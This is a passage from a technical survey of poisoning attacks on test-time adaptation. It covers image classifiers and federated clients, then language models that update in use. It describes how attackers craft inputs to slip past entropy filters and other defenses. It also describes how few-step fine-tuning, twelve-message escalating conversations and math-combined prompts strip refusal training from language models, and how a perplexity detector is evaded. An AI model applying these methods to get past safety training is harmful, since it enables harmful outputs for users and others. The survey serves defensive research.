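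Robust batch statistics have the same weakness. In the tests by Su and colleagues, the malicious images apparently arrived in separate batches. Every activation in such a batch is malicious, so the attacker controls the median, and the model takes its entropy step using the resulting values. The next benign batch has an accurate median, but the layer then multiplies the normalized activations by a γ that the attacker has already changed.

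## Defenses that filter inputs or restrain weight updates

Robust batch statistics don't protect the weights that adaptation updates, so an operator needs other defenses for them. The operator can choose which inputs the model learns from, limit how far updates can move it, or harden the source model and clean incoming images. Researchers developed most of these measures to keep adaptation stable on difficult data and only later tried them against attackers.

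### Learning only from confident inputs

EATA and SAR compute the entropy of each prediction and leave inputs whose predictions exceed an entropy threshold out of the gradient step. The service still returns a label for those inputs. Filtering does little harm to accuracy. Without an attacker, EATA's error on CIFAR-100-C was 32.2%, compared with 60.3% for Tent.

Su and colleagues also tested a strict threshold of 0.05 × log K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes this is an entropy of 0.115, so an input passes only if the model gives one class a probability of at least about 98%. This restrains an attacker because images that leave the model undecided no longer contribute to the update, and images that pass change the weights slowly, since a confident prediction produces a small gradient. In the two-class example used earlier, the entropy step moved a logit by 0.071 at 98% confidence,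 about a third of the largest possible step.

The next table compares the benign error, in percent, of Tent, which has no filter, with that of EATA and SAR. The Notch High Entropy (NHE) attack leaves the model uncertain while ruling out the true class, and the Balanced Low Entropy (BLE) attack makes it confidently wrong. The feature constraint keeps each malicious image's internal activations close to those of its clean original.

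| Benchmark | Attack | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | None | 19.7 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | NHE, no constraint | 72.8 | 21.9 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | NHE, with constraint | 73.9 | 29.7 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | BLE, with constraint | 54.1 | 45.2 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | None | 60.3 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | NHE, no constraint | 81.5 | 32.2 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | NHE, with constraint | 92.1 | 37.9 | 56.1 |
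| CIFAR-100-C | BLE, with constraint | 73.9 | 47.3 | 43.3 |

Without the constraint, NHE ruined Tent but barely affected EATA or SAR, as expected of methods that filter out uncertain inputs. With the constraint, it raised SAR's error on CIFAR-100-C by 24 points, probably because an image with ordinary features rarely produces a completely uncertain prediction, so more of the malicious images fall below the filter's threshold. If so, getting past the filter is a side effect, because Su and colleagues introduced the constraint to make the harm carry over to other people's images.

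BLE is designed to get past the threshold. EATA also discounts inputs whose predictions resemble recent ones, and the two checks together hold up well against ordinary evasion attacks. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four such attacks, raised EATA's error on CIFAR-10-C from 18.0% to 19.1%, and the Greedy Model Space Attack raised it to at most 22.8%. BLE raised it to 45.2% because it spreads its wrong labels across the classes and keeps the features ordinary.

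An entropy threshold filters inputs by the model's confidence, so it can admit inputs that the model confidently mislabels. An attacker can exploit this without altering any pixels. When Hoang and colleagues resubmitted ordinary images that the model had mislabeled, EATA's error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 13 points.

### What filters leave in the batch

The malicious images that Nguyen and Nguyen crafted for their trigger attack had lower entropy than benign images, so an entropy threshold would tend to keep them and discard benign ones. With the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C, the targeted ASR was 90.2% against EATA and 95.9% against SAR, compared with 89.6% against Tent. They attribute the low entropy to the optimization minimizing uncertainty, but this doesn't quite fit their method. The attack loss scores only the triggered images and the stealth loss only the benign ones, so neither directly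 rewards confident predictions on the malicious images.

The filters would probably have failed even if every malicious image had high entropy, because images left out of the gradient step still affect the batch statistics, which the trigger attack mainly works through. The Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) also bypassed EATA's selection step through the batch statistics.

An operator could close part of the gap by running each batch twice, first to find images with uncertain predictions and then without those images to compute the statistics. This would double the forward computation and still admit malicious images with confident predictions. None of the attack experiments described so far included this defense.

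SoTTA screens more strictly, learning only from inputs with a high top-class probability and keeping them in a small memory balanced over the predicted classes. It resisted the targeted DIA far better than Tent did, but was no better against the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA). Its resistance to DIA plausibly comes from taking part of its statistics from outside the current batch, which screening alone would not do.

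SAR and SoTTA also change the gradient step. If g is the gradient of the entropy at weights θ, sharpness-aware minimization computes a second gradient at

θ + ρg/‖g‖,

a short distance ρ away in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, and applies that second gradient to θ. This favors weights at which small disturbances change the entropy little, so one odd batch is less likely to tip the model into collapse. It needs two gradient computations instead of one. It does not help the model tell right from wrong, because entropy can also be low and flat around a confident mistake.

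### Slowing the weights, or pulling them back

Other defenses limit the effect of any malicious images that get through. Suppose every malicious update shifts a weight by the same small amount δ.

An exponential moving average (EMA) delays the damage. With a momentum of 0.999, the value that Su and colleagues used, the latest weights have moved 500δ after 500 updates while their average has moved about 107δ. After 2,000 updates the average has moved about 1,136δ, more than half as far as the latest weights, and it keeps going. (This treats the pushes as constant. In practice, they may weaken if the averaged model also supplies the pseudo-labels.)

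Random restoration puts a ceiling on the damage. After each update, the service sets each weight back to its source value with a small probability p. The expected displacement d then follows

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − p)(dₜ + δ),

which settles at (1 − p)δ/p. With p = 0.01, the setting in Su and colleagues' tests, that is 99δ. However long the attack lasts, it moves the weights on average no further than 99 unopposed updates would. ROID reaches a similar ceiling without randomness by mixing some of the source weights back in as it adapts. The ceiling applies to benign learning too, so the model also keeps less of what it learns from ordinary inputs.

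A full reset every N batches limits the displacement to Nδ, and the average displacement between resets is about half that. On average, a reset every 200 batches therefore restrains the weights about as much as restoration with p = 0.01. With scheduled resets, however, the damage grows until each reset and then vanishes, so users who arrive just before a reset get the worst predictions.

SAR resets the model only when a running average of the entropy falls very low, a sign that the model may have collapsed. NHE still did great damage to SAR on CIFAR-100-C, so this safeguard does not stop attacks that spoil predictions without triggering a reset, or that resume after one. An attacker might also force resets by sending a stream of images that the model classifies very confidently, which would deprive other users of the benefits of adaptation.

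### Adding the measures to plain entropy minimization

Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C and added measures one by one. The table gives benign error in percent. The source model had an error of 43.8% without adaptation, and Tent had 19.7% without an attack.

| Measures added | BLE attack | NHE attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2 | 35.9 |
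| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Threshold, augmentation and EMA | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Threshold, augmentation, EMA and restoration | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| Restoration only | 29.7 | 50.7 |

(The printed row for restoration only has no mark for entropy minimization, but a model that learned nothing would have stayed at 43.8%.)

The threshold halved the error under NHE but helped much less against BLE, where the error stayed above the unadapted model's. Restoration greatly reduced the error under BLE, but under NHE the error was still higher than the unadapted model's. Restoration therefore reduces the drift, as the ceiling predicts, but 99 updates under NHE are evidently enough to do serious harm.

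Augmentation made the largest difference among the measures added to the threshold, with a further reduction of 22 points under BLE and 16 under NHE. The service makes altered copies of each image, as CoTTA does, and trains the model to give the copies and the original consistent predictions. Su and colleagues suggest that the alterations push a malicious image away from the attacker's chosen direction. Cropping or blurring an image often stops a pattern of tiny pixel changes from working.

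They also call EMA very effective, but this experiment can't show that. They added EMA only after the threshold and augmentation, when the error was already close to what Tent achieves without an attacker, so EMA had little room to reduce it further. They didn't test EMA alone or augmentation without the threshold. They also don't report the error of each combination without an attack, which would show how much the defenses raise error in normal use.

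Augmentation protects against crafted images, but it made the model more vulnerable in the resubmission experiments by Hoang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because cropping can destroy a crafted pattern, while a naturally difficult photograph remains difficult after it is cropped.

Su and colleagues' attacker also didn't search for images that would survive these measures. The surrogate model was trained on the protected service's outputs, but the search for malicious pixels had no augmentation step.

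### A trigger attack on CoTTA

CoTTA combines EMA weights, predictions averaged over augmented copies and random restoration. Nguyen and Nguyen tested their trigger attack on it, apparently on CIFAR-10-C. With the wave trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.1% without an attack and 13.6% with one, far below the 90–96% they measured against the other five methods. Applying simple augmentations such as blurs, crops and flips to the malicious images raised the ASR to 41.4%. The patch trigger gave similar results, with an ASR of 13.0% before the augmentations and 41.6% after.

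They credit the initial resistance to the exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. In their account, ordinary perturbations are brittle noise that the average cancels out, while augmentation makes the perturbations produce consistent gradients that accumulate in it. That explanation is doubtful because the attacker optimizes the images against fixed initial weights, and most of the effect comes from the batch statistics, which an average of past weights does not protect. The resistance more likely comes from CoTTA's augmented copies, since altering the images before they pass through the network also alters their contribution to the statistics. This would explain why images that tolerate augmentation were so much more effective. Running the attack on Tent with only an EMA added would help settle the question.

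The attacker recovered a good part of the lost success with a generic trick, without optimizing against CoTTA. The 41% success rate is still less than half the rate against the undefended methods, so CoTTA gives real protection against an attacker who makes little effort to defeat it.

### Training the source model on adversarial images

Adversarial training changes the pixels of training images, within a limit, to raise the model's loss, and trains the model to give the same labels anyway. The model's activations then change less when pixels change, which should limit the harm a malicious image does through either route. The defense requires a new source model, and the operator needs the labeled training data to train it.

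On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the targeted attack success rate by about 80% when eight images in a batch of 200 were malicious. With 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Adversarial training prepares a model only for changes up to a set limit, but the malicious images in their main experiments can have any valid pixel values. Even if each image can shift the batch's mean and variance only slightly, the effects of many images add up.

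Adversarial training considerably lowers a source model's accuracy on unattacked images. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained source models on three image collections, each with four domains. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles. In each test, a network trained on three domains and then labeled images from the fourth. Averaged over the four domains, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 58.1% on PACS, from 75.3% to 51.9% on VLCS and from 62.6% to 38.0% on OfficeHome.

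In return, malicious images barely reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy any further. Its accuracy on PACS was 57.8% when every image was malicious, while the ordinary source model fell to 37.6%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because the attacker crafted the images on a separate surrogate model, and perturbations often transfer poorly to a model trained differently. An attacker with access to the robust model's weights would probably do more damage.

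### Cleaning the images on arrival

A service can also alter every image before the model processes it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Cong and colleagues tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, random resizing and adversarial training against their test-time poisoning attacks (TePA), and concluded that none was effective.

The way TePA makes its malicious images suggests why the preprocessing defenses fail. Bit-depth reduction to four bits rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, 17/255 apart. A change of 8/255 often disappears in the rounding, but TePA allows changes of 32/255, almost two full levels. Random resizing also fails because the attacker's search already resizes the image at random to avoid relying on one surrogate. The resulting images therefore still work after the defense resizes them. For the attack on DUA, the malicious images contain plain random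 noise, which has no delicate pattern to destroy.

In a different experiment, again on PACS, Koziak and Guo found that the same kind of preprocessing helped a great deal. They applied a single transformation to every image before Tent processed it. When every image was malicious, Tent's accuracy was 27.8% without preprocessing, 37.6% with blurring, 65.9% with a filter that removes fine detail and 75.8% with JPEG compression. On unattacked images, JPEG compression lowered accuracy only from 85.3% to 84.6%.

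Koziak and Guo used larger images, with changes of at most 8/255, and much of the benefit they found comes from labeling the malicious images themselves correctly. Cong and colleagues measured how a model handles benign images after it has learned from malicious ones. The JPEG result therefore doesn't show that other users are protected.

### Reliability-guided ensembling

Koziak and Guo propose SAFER, a defense that wraps around an existing TTA method and operates on each batch. It relies on the premise that crafted perturbations are fragile, so blurred or filtered copies of a malicious image should agree with each other while the unaltered original stands out.

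1. Make four random copies of every image. Each copy goes through up to three alterations, at least one of which is a blur or a filter that removes fine detail.
2. Run the original and the four copies (five "views") through the network and record the features of each.
3. Standardize each feature over the batch, and score each view by its average correlation with the other four.
4. Set negative scores to zero, discard the view with the lowest score, and scale the remaining scores so that they add up to one.
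5. Average the predictions with these scores as weights. The TTA method uses the average in place of its usual single prediction, both to label the images and to update itself.

For example, suppose the original scores 0.2 and the copies score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. SAFER drops the original and weights the copies 0.21, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.29.

SAFER computes the scores over the whole batch, so every image in the batch gets the same five weights. If ten of the 200 images in a shared service's batch are malicious, the originals of the other 190 will agree well with their copies, and SAFER may keep the original view for every image, including the malicious ones. The rule that drops the outlier is therefore best suited to batches that are mostly malicious. Malicious images can also influence which views the service uses for benign ones, and the experiments do not examine this new connection between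 users.

The experiments used an 18-layer ResNet with BN and batches of 64. The attacker trained a surrogate model on labeled data similar to the test domain, used it to craft malicious versions of the test images, and substituted them for a chosen share of each batch. The table gives percent accuracy over all images, including malicious ones, averaged over the four domains of each collection.

| Collection | Model | None malicious | Half malicious | All malicious |
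|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Adversarially trained, no adaptation | 58.1 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| PACS | Tent | 85.3 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| PACS | Tent with SAFER | 84.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| VLCS | Adversarially trained, no adaptation | 51.9 | 51.9 | 51.8 |
| VLCS | Tent | 72.2 | 47.1 | 25.1 |
| VLCS | Tent with SAFER | 69.4 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| OfficeHome | Adversarially trained, no adaptation | 38.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
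| OfficeHome | Tent | 63.2 | 35.0 | 9.5 |
| OfficeHome | Tent with SAFER | 59.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 |

SAFER recovers most of the accuracy that Tent loses under attack, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked images by one to four percentage points. EATA's filter gave no protection in these tests, and EATA reached only 52.4% accuracy on PACS when half the images were malicious.

These figures are a poor measure of the harm to other people, because they mix benign and malicious images. As a rough check, if Tent labeled benign and malicious images in a mixed PACS stream as well as it does in unmixed ones, its accuracy would be halfway between 85.3% and 27.8%, or 56.6%. The measured 53.1% is only 3.5 points lower. Most of Tent's drop in accuracy therefore comes from wrong labels on the malicious images, which is ordinary evasion. The attack objective is consistent with this, since it maximizes the model's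 loss on each malicious image and doesn't take other people's images into account. When Su and colleagues used that objective on CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error on benign images did not rise.

Much of SAFER's benefit also comes from the alterations rather than the scoring. On PACS with all images malicious, a plain average over the five views reached 76.8% and SAFER's weighting reached 79.8%. With half the images malicious, the figures were 80.4% and 80.8%, and JPEG compression alone reached 80.1%. SAFER runs five views forward and backward through the network, so it needs about five times Tent's computation. Koziak and Guo suggest using two copies instead of four to keep most of the gain at about three times Tent's computation.

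A variant, SAFER-A, gives the original image more weight when it agrees with its copies. SAFER-A raised accuracy on unattacked PACS images to 85.8%, slightly above Tent, but accuracy with all images malicious dropped to 63.8%. The drop came from the settings, which give the original 28% of the weight even when its features have a cosine similarity of zero with those of its copies.

### When the attacker knows the defense

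SAFER faced an informed attacker in a test on PACS paintings with all images malicious. Its copies differ randomly each time, which makes a simple gradient unreliable, but the attacker can average the gradient over several random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell to 13–18% with one draw per step and to 6–7% with eight, not far above unprotected Tent. Against images from the surrogate, SAFER had kept 73% accuracy, and replacing the usual search with AutoAttack had made no difference. SAFER, SAFER-A and the plain average all failed in much the same way, so a better scoring rule is unlikely to fix the problem.

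The informed attacker who broke the defense both knew about SAFER and had the deployed predictor's weights, which were needed to differentiate through it. Someone who knows that the service uses SAFER but has only a surrogate could still use that surrogate to average over random copies. This attacker is more realistic, but Koziak and Guo did not test it. They justify their focus on surrogate attacks partly by saying that it matches the setting in which researchers first identified the risks of TTA, but Wu and colleagues, whom they cite for this, gave their attacker the current weights.

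An operator should assume that attackers will learn about a defense. Cong and colleagues let their attacker know the TTA method because they argue that such methods should be public, so that others can vet them before deployment, as cryptographers do with ciphers. The same reasoning applies to a threshold or an averaging rule. Entropy filters have been tested against such attackers, since BLE aims for confident mistakes because these filters use thresholds. FCA simulates the service's own update, including SoTTA's. None of these experiments optimized an attack against EMA, random restoration, scheduled resets or JPEG compression, so the good results for those defenses are provisional.

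The table includes the two defenses of the batch statistics for comparison. FCA's results are for CIFAR-10-C, as are those for BLE and NHE.

| Measure | Route covered | Cost | Strongest attack tested | Did the attacker prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in training-time statistics | Batch statistics | Part of the gain from adaptation | FCA: TeBN's error 36.2%, against 38.9% undefended | Yes, with DIA |
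| Median normalization | Batch statistics | Up to 3 points | FCA images crafted on ordinary BN: largely ineffective | Yes, with DIA |
| Entropy threshold (EATA, SAR) | Weights | None measured | BLE: EATA's error from 18.0% to 45.2% | Yes |
| SoTTA's screening and sharpness-aware step | Weights, statistics in part | Second gradient computation | FCA: error from 20.3% to 38.4% | Yes |
| Consistency over augmented copies | Weights | Extra passes through the network | BLE: 24.0% error, with a threshold | No |
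| EMA of the weights | Weights | Slower adaptation | Trigger attack on CoTTA: 41.4% ASR | Only by augmenting images |
| Random restoration | Weights | Some of what the model has learned | NHE: 50.7% error when used alone | No |
| Scheduled full reset | Weights | Gains accumulated since the last reset | None | No |
| Adversarial training | Both | 22–25 points on unattacked images | DIA with 32 images: ASR above 70% | Yes |
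| JPEG, bit depth, resizing | Both, in principle | Under 1 point for JPEG | TePA: none effective | Only for resizing |
| SAFER | Weights; mainly the malicious image's own label | 1–4 points, five times the computation | Expectation over transformation: accuracy 6–7% | Yes, with the weights |

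## Poisoning of federated clients and of language models that learn in use

In every attack described so far, the attacker and the victim used the same copy of a model. Federated systems give each participant a separate copy, so the attacker can't get malicious images into the victim's batch. A malicious participant can still harm the others, because a server regularly merges what the copies have learned.

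In federated learning, many devices or organizations, called clients, improve one model without pooling their data. In each round, the server sends out the current weights, the clients update them on their own data, and the server combines the changes. Federated TTA works the same way, except that clients adapt to the unlabeled inputs they receive in use. The shared weights θ become

θ + η Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) Δᵢ,

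where Δᵢ is client i's change to the weights, nᵢ the number of inputs behind that change, n the total number of inputs, and η a step size.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) attacks this arrangement through the inputs of malicious clients. A malicious client adapts to its crafted images and uploads the resulting change. The server mixes that change into the shared model, and the benign clients download the result and continue from it. The malicious images never leave the attacker's device. If ten clients process equally many inputs and only one shifts a weight, by δ, the shared weight moves by δ/10 (taking η as 1). If five malicious clients each shift it by δ, it moves by δ/2.

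The attacker sees only the shared model and their own data, and may not take part in every round. To look ordinary, they limit the pixel changes and the size of the change they upload. They also estimate what the other clients will contribute from how the shared model changed in earlier rounds. The rest of the method (a surrogate model, a feature constraint, and the NHE and BLE objectives) follows Su and colleagues.

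The threat model also lets the attacker control the client's training process. The crafted images therefore seem unnecessary, since the attacker could upload any weights they liked. Poisoning the inputs makes more sense for an attacker who can only influence what the client receives, such as the scene in front of its camera.

The threat model has one malicious client, but in the main tests five of the ten clients were malicious. Half the images in each malicious client's batch were malicious, which made up a quarter of all images. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the benign clients' images at severity 5.

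| Benchmark | Method | No attack, updates shared | Attack, nothing shared | Attack, updates shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent | 81.2 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 81.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 68.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | CoTTA | 65.9 | 61.7 | 50.7 |

Under attack, sharing updates lowered the benign clients' accuracy by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C, about equally for Tent and CoTTA. On CIFAR-100-C, this left Tent only two points above the unadapted model, which scored 53.2%, and CoTTA below it. CoTTA's benign clients lost 3 to 5 points even when nothing was shared and no malicious client could reach them, so something else must have differed between the runs. Iftee and colleagues instead attribute CoTTA's larger losses to the larger number of weights it updates.

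Benign accuracy varied by less than half a point among the four rules the server used to combine updates. These were FedAvg, which is the weighted average above, and FedProx, pFedGraph and FedAMP, which cope in different ways with clients whose data differ. Unlike robust rules such as the geometric median, none of the four tries to exclude malicious updates. Robust rules might help, although *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) found that they remain vulnerable in ordinary federated learning when attackers adapt to them.

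### How language models learn in use

Language models such as Llama and Qwen have no BN layers. They normalize the activations of each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so attacks through batch statistics don't apply to them, and neither do defenses such as median normalization. An attacker can affect other users only through weights shared with them.

The usual training signal is the next-token loss,

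L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is low when the model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it. Its exponential is the perplexity. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Unlike entropy minimization, this loss has a true target, because the next token is there in the text. That also gives an attacker more control than they have over an image classifier. A malicious image arrives without a label, whereas a malicious text supplies both the input and the answer the model should learn.

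Researchers have studied several ways for language models to learn in use. *Test-time training* (also the full name of TTT, the rotation-guessing method for images) takes a few gradient steps on the prompt, or on examples related to it, before the model answers. *Test-time reinforcement learning* has the model answer each unlabeled test question many times and rewards the most common answer. In *conversational learning*, the model takes a gradient step on each message a user sends. Companies also retrain shared models on user feedback, which happens after the model answers but can affect all its users.

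| Way of learning | How long the changed weights last | Whose answers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | One answer | The requester's |
| Conversational learning | One conversation | The same user's later answers |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | The whole set of questions, and longer if the operator keeps the model | Everyone whose questions are in the set, and later users |
| Retraining on user feedback | Until a later version replaces them | All users' |

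Most of the security studies measure how often jailbreaks succeed, not how often the model gives wrong answers. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. ASR in these studies is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills, usually as judged by another language model.

### Weights that last for one answer

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested whether a model still refuses a harmful request after a few gradient steps. They trained it on the request alone, on a few examples of a model beginning to comply with other harmful requests, or on the opening of a compliant answer to the request. The service restored the original weights after each answer.

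The main tests used 50 harmful requests and seven open models. The table covers six of the models and gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries, after five gradient steps. These steps changed all the weights in the first three models, but only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, in the others.

| Model | No training | Trained on the request | Trained on examples | Trained on an answer's opening |
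|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 8 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 8 | 96 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 20 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 2 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 2 | 78 | 96 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 94 | 92 |

Refusal training mostly disappears when the attacker supplies the training text. The evidence that training on an unmodified request does harm is weaker. Antonelli and colleagues report that it raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 17% when only the adapter changed, and conclude that test-time training by itself erodes safety. For single models, they cite the increase at whichever number of steps did the most damage. Gemma's rate, for example, rose from 10% to 18% after one step but was 6–8% after two, five or ten. The test used 50 requests, so the eight-point rise is only four requests. Llama 3 8B supports their conclusion better, because its rate stayed at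 20–24% after two, five and ten steps.

They also had to correct for the judge's errors. A model trained repeatedly on one short text may just repeat it or produce gibberish, and the judge labeled all 50 such outputs in a test set as harmful. The published rates therefore count only answers that also pass a check for real content.

On a commercial fine-tuning service, training on examples raised the attack success rate against GPT-OSS 120B to 100% after ten steps, while training on the request alone had no effect. The experiment used a fine-tuning service because no provider offered a dedicated interface for test-time training. Customers of the service can already train the model on text of their choosing, so the result is stronger evidence about fine-tuning than about test-time training.

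The attacker corrupts only a private copy of the model and gets a harmful answer from it, so this is a jailbreak and does not change anyone else's answers. Resetting the model after each answer protects later users, as it does with an image classifier, but the attacker already has the harmful answer by then.

Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that the provider runs after each update. It measures how much the update lowered the model's perplexity on 100 secret pairs of harmful requests and compliant openings, then divides the average drop by its standard deviation. The provider rejects the update if this score exceeds a threshold (0.77 for Qwen3 8B). In tests on four models trained on examples, the detector caught every attack and flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. They expect that an attacker who knows or guesses the secret pairs could evade it, but they did not test this.

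### Weights that last for one conversation

The same detector failed when the model learned from a conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a chat service that answers a message, takes a gradient step on that message alone, and uses the changed adapter for the next answer. The service discards the adapter when the session ends. (Some agents keep notes in files between sessions and leave their weights alone, but *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) found that routine conversations can make those notes less secure over time.)

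The update rule in these experiments prefers the inputs that EATA and SAR would reject. If s is the logarithm of a message's perplexity and τ a threshold, the message gets a weight of

λ · exp(s − τ) if s > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A message with s = 5 therefore counts about 7.4 times as much as one with s = 3. This weighting suits a model that should learn unfamiliar material, but it offers no protection against unusual text from an attacker. Raising τ from 0 to 3 changed the ASR by at most four points.

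Each attack was a series of twelve messages that began harmlessly and gradually moved toward a harmful request. The service trained on the first eleven messages but not on the last. Gradual escalation can also jailbreak a model with fixed weights, so Feng and colleagues ran each series twice, once with the updates on and once with them off. The table gives the attack success rate over 100 harmful requests, in percent.

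| Model | One try, updates off | One try, updates on | Ten tries, updates off | Ten tries, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59 | 72 | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 63 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13 | 23 | 19 | 43 |

On the two Qwen models, the conversation alone accounted for most of the effect. On Llama and Gemma, learning more than doubled the rate over ten tries.

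The mechanism resembles the linear example for image classifiers, in which an update on input x moved the prediction for another input y in proportion to x·y. Here the change in the log-probability of an answer is approximately the sum, over all updates, of each update's dot product with the gradient of that log-probability. Only updates on text close to the final request should therefore help the attacker. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the increase mostly disappeared when the model answered the same messages but trained on replacement texts, whether these were harmless messages on the same topic, harmful ones on a different topic, or unrelated instructions.

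The effect also hardly spread beyond the attacker's own topic. In a test on Qwen3 8B, the adapted model complied with the harmful request from its own session 8% of the time when asked without the preceding conversation, compared with 1% for the original model. It complied with requests from the other 99 sessions 2.1% of the time. If a service mistakenly shared this adapter between users, this attack would probably have little effect on the others, though an attacker who wanted to reach them would design it differently.

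This narrowness explains why the perplexity detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions on Qwen3 8B, 73 of which had succeeded. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of the secret answers by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The score is 1, which is above the threshold. If the standard deviation is 20 instead, because a few answers became much more likely and most hardly changed, the score is 0.5 and the update passes. Checking each step of the conversation separately didn't help, since at the published threshold the detector then flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of ordinary ones.

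Screening the messages before training worked far better. A separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe flagged every attack before the final request, at about the seventh message on average. The test included only attack sessions, so it did not measure false alarms, and the attacker did not try to evade the screen. Feng and colleagues also tried two jailbreaks that avoid openly harmful messages until the end, and learning did not consistently make them more successful. Messages mild enough to pass the screen may therefore teach the model too little to help an attacker.

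### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning again puts other people at risk, because one set of weights learns from a stream of questions. The method samples many answers to each question, takes the most common one as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely.

The majority answer is a pseudo-label, and it reinforces mistakes much as entropy minimization does. Take the earlier two-class model, with answers A and B in place of the classes. If the vote favors A, the expected reward is p, the probability of A, and its derivative with respect to the logit s is

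p(1 − p).

The entropy step was s·p(1 − p). The two steps differ most when p is near 50%. At p = 60%, the entropy step is about 0.10 and the majority-vote step is 0.24, so majority voting more quickly raises the probability of an answer that is only slightly more likely than the alternative.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when harmful requests enter such a stream. They used five small Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They added harmful requests from one of three jailbreak collections to a set of competition mathematics problems, with 60% as many requests as problems.

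The models mostly became safer. The ASR on similar requests fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens whichever behavior already dominates, refusal or compliance. Their results fit this only partly, since Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 74% of the requests in one collection before learning and with none afterward.

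Another of their explanations accounts for this better. The method takes the last token of each answer as its label. Refusals tend to end with the same token, while harmful answers end with many different ones. If 20 of 64 answers are refusals with the same last token, and no last token occurs more than five times among the other 44, the refusals win the vote with less than a third of the answers. This problem doesn't arise for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

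Accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped in every combination. The table gives it in percent, with the range over the three jailbreak collections in the last column. The runs with harmful requests lasted longer, so the models received the same proportion of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before learning | After learning, problems only | After learning, harmful requests mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
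| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7–13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3–36.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2–6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1–21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0–9.0 |

Of the language-model studies, this one most resembles an indiscriminate attack on an image classifier. The models answered unaltered problems less accurately because other inputs had changed their weights. In eight of the nine Llama combinations, the model did worse than if it had never learned. Its answers had collapsed into stock phrases, such as saying that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0. Differences of a few points should be read with caution, because the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after learning from the problems alone is 14.0% in one table and 11.0% in another.

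Harmless inputs also did damage, as they did when image classifiers were repeatedly given the same hard images. When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests, the attack success rate on a jailbreak collection rose by 2 to 16 points, probably because the models learned to comply with requests in general.

A deliberate attack combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem in one prompt, so that the reward for solving the problem also reinforced compliance. The share of requests that Llama 3 8B fulfilled in a separate jailbreak collection rose from about 1% to 45%, while its mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. The attack prompts made up the entire stream, which is much more than an attacker on a shared service could count on. When the harmful requests in the prompts came from another collection, the same model's attack success rate rose for a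 while and then returned to its starting level.

The only defense they tested gives no reward when the majority answer isn't a number. It worked for Qwen2.5 0.5B when the harmful requests came separately, since refusals and harmful answers seldom end in a number. It failed against the combined prompts because the answers to those did end in a number. Like an entropy threshold, the filter checks a property that an attacker can give to a malicious input.

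### Weights that all users share

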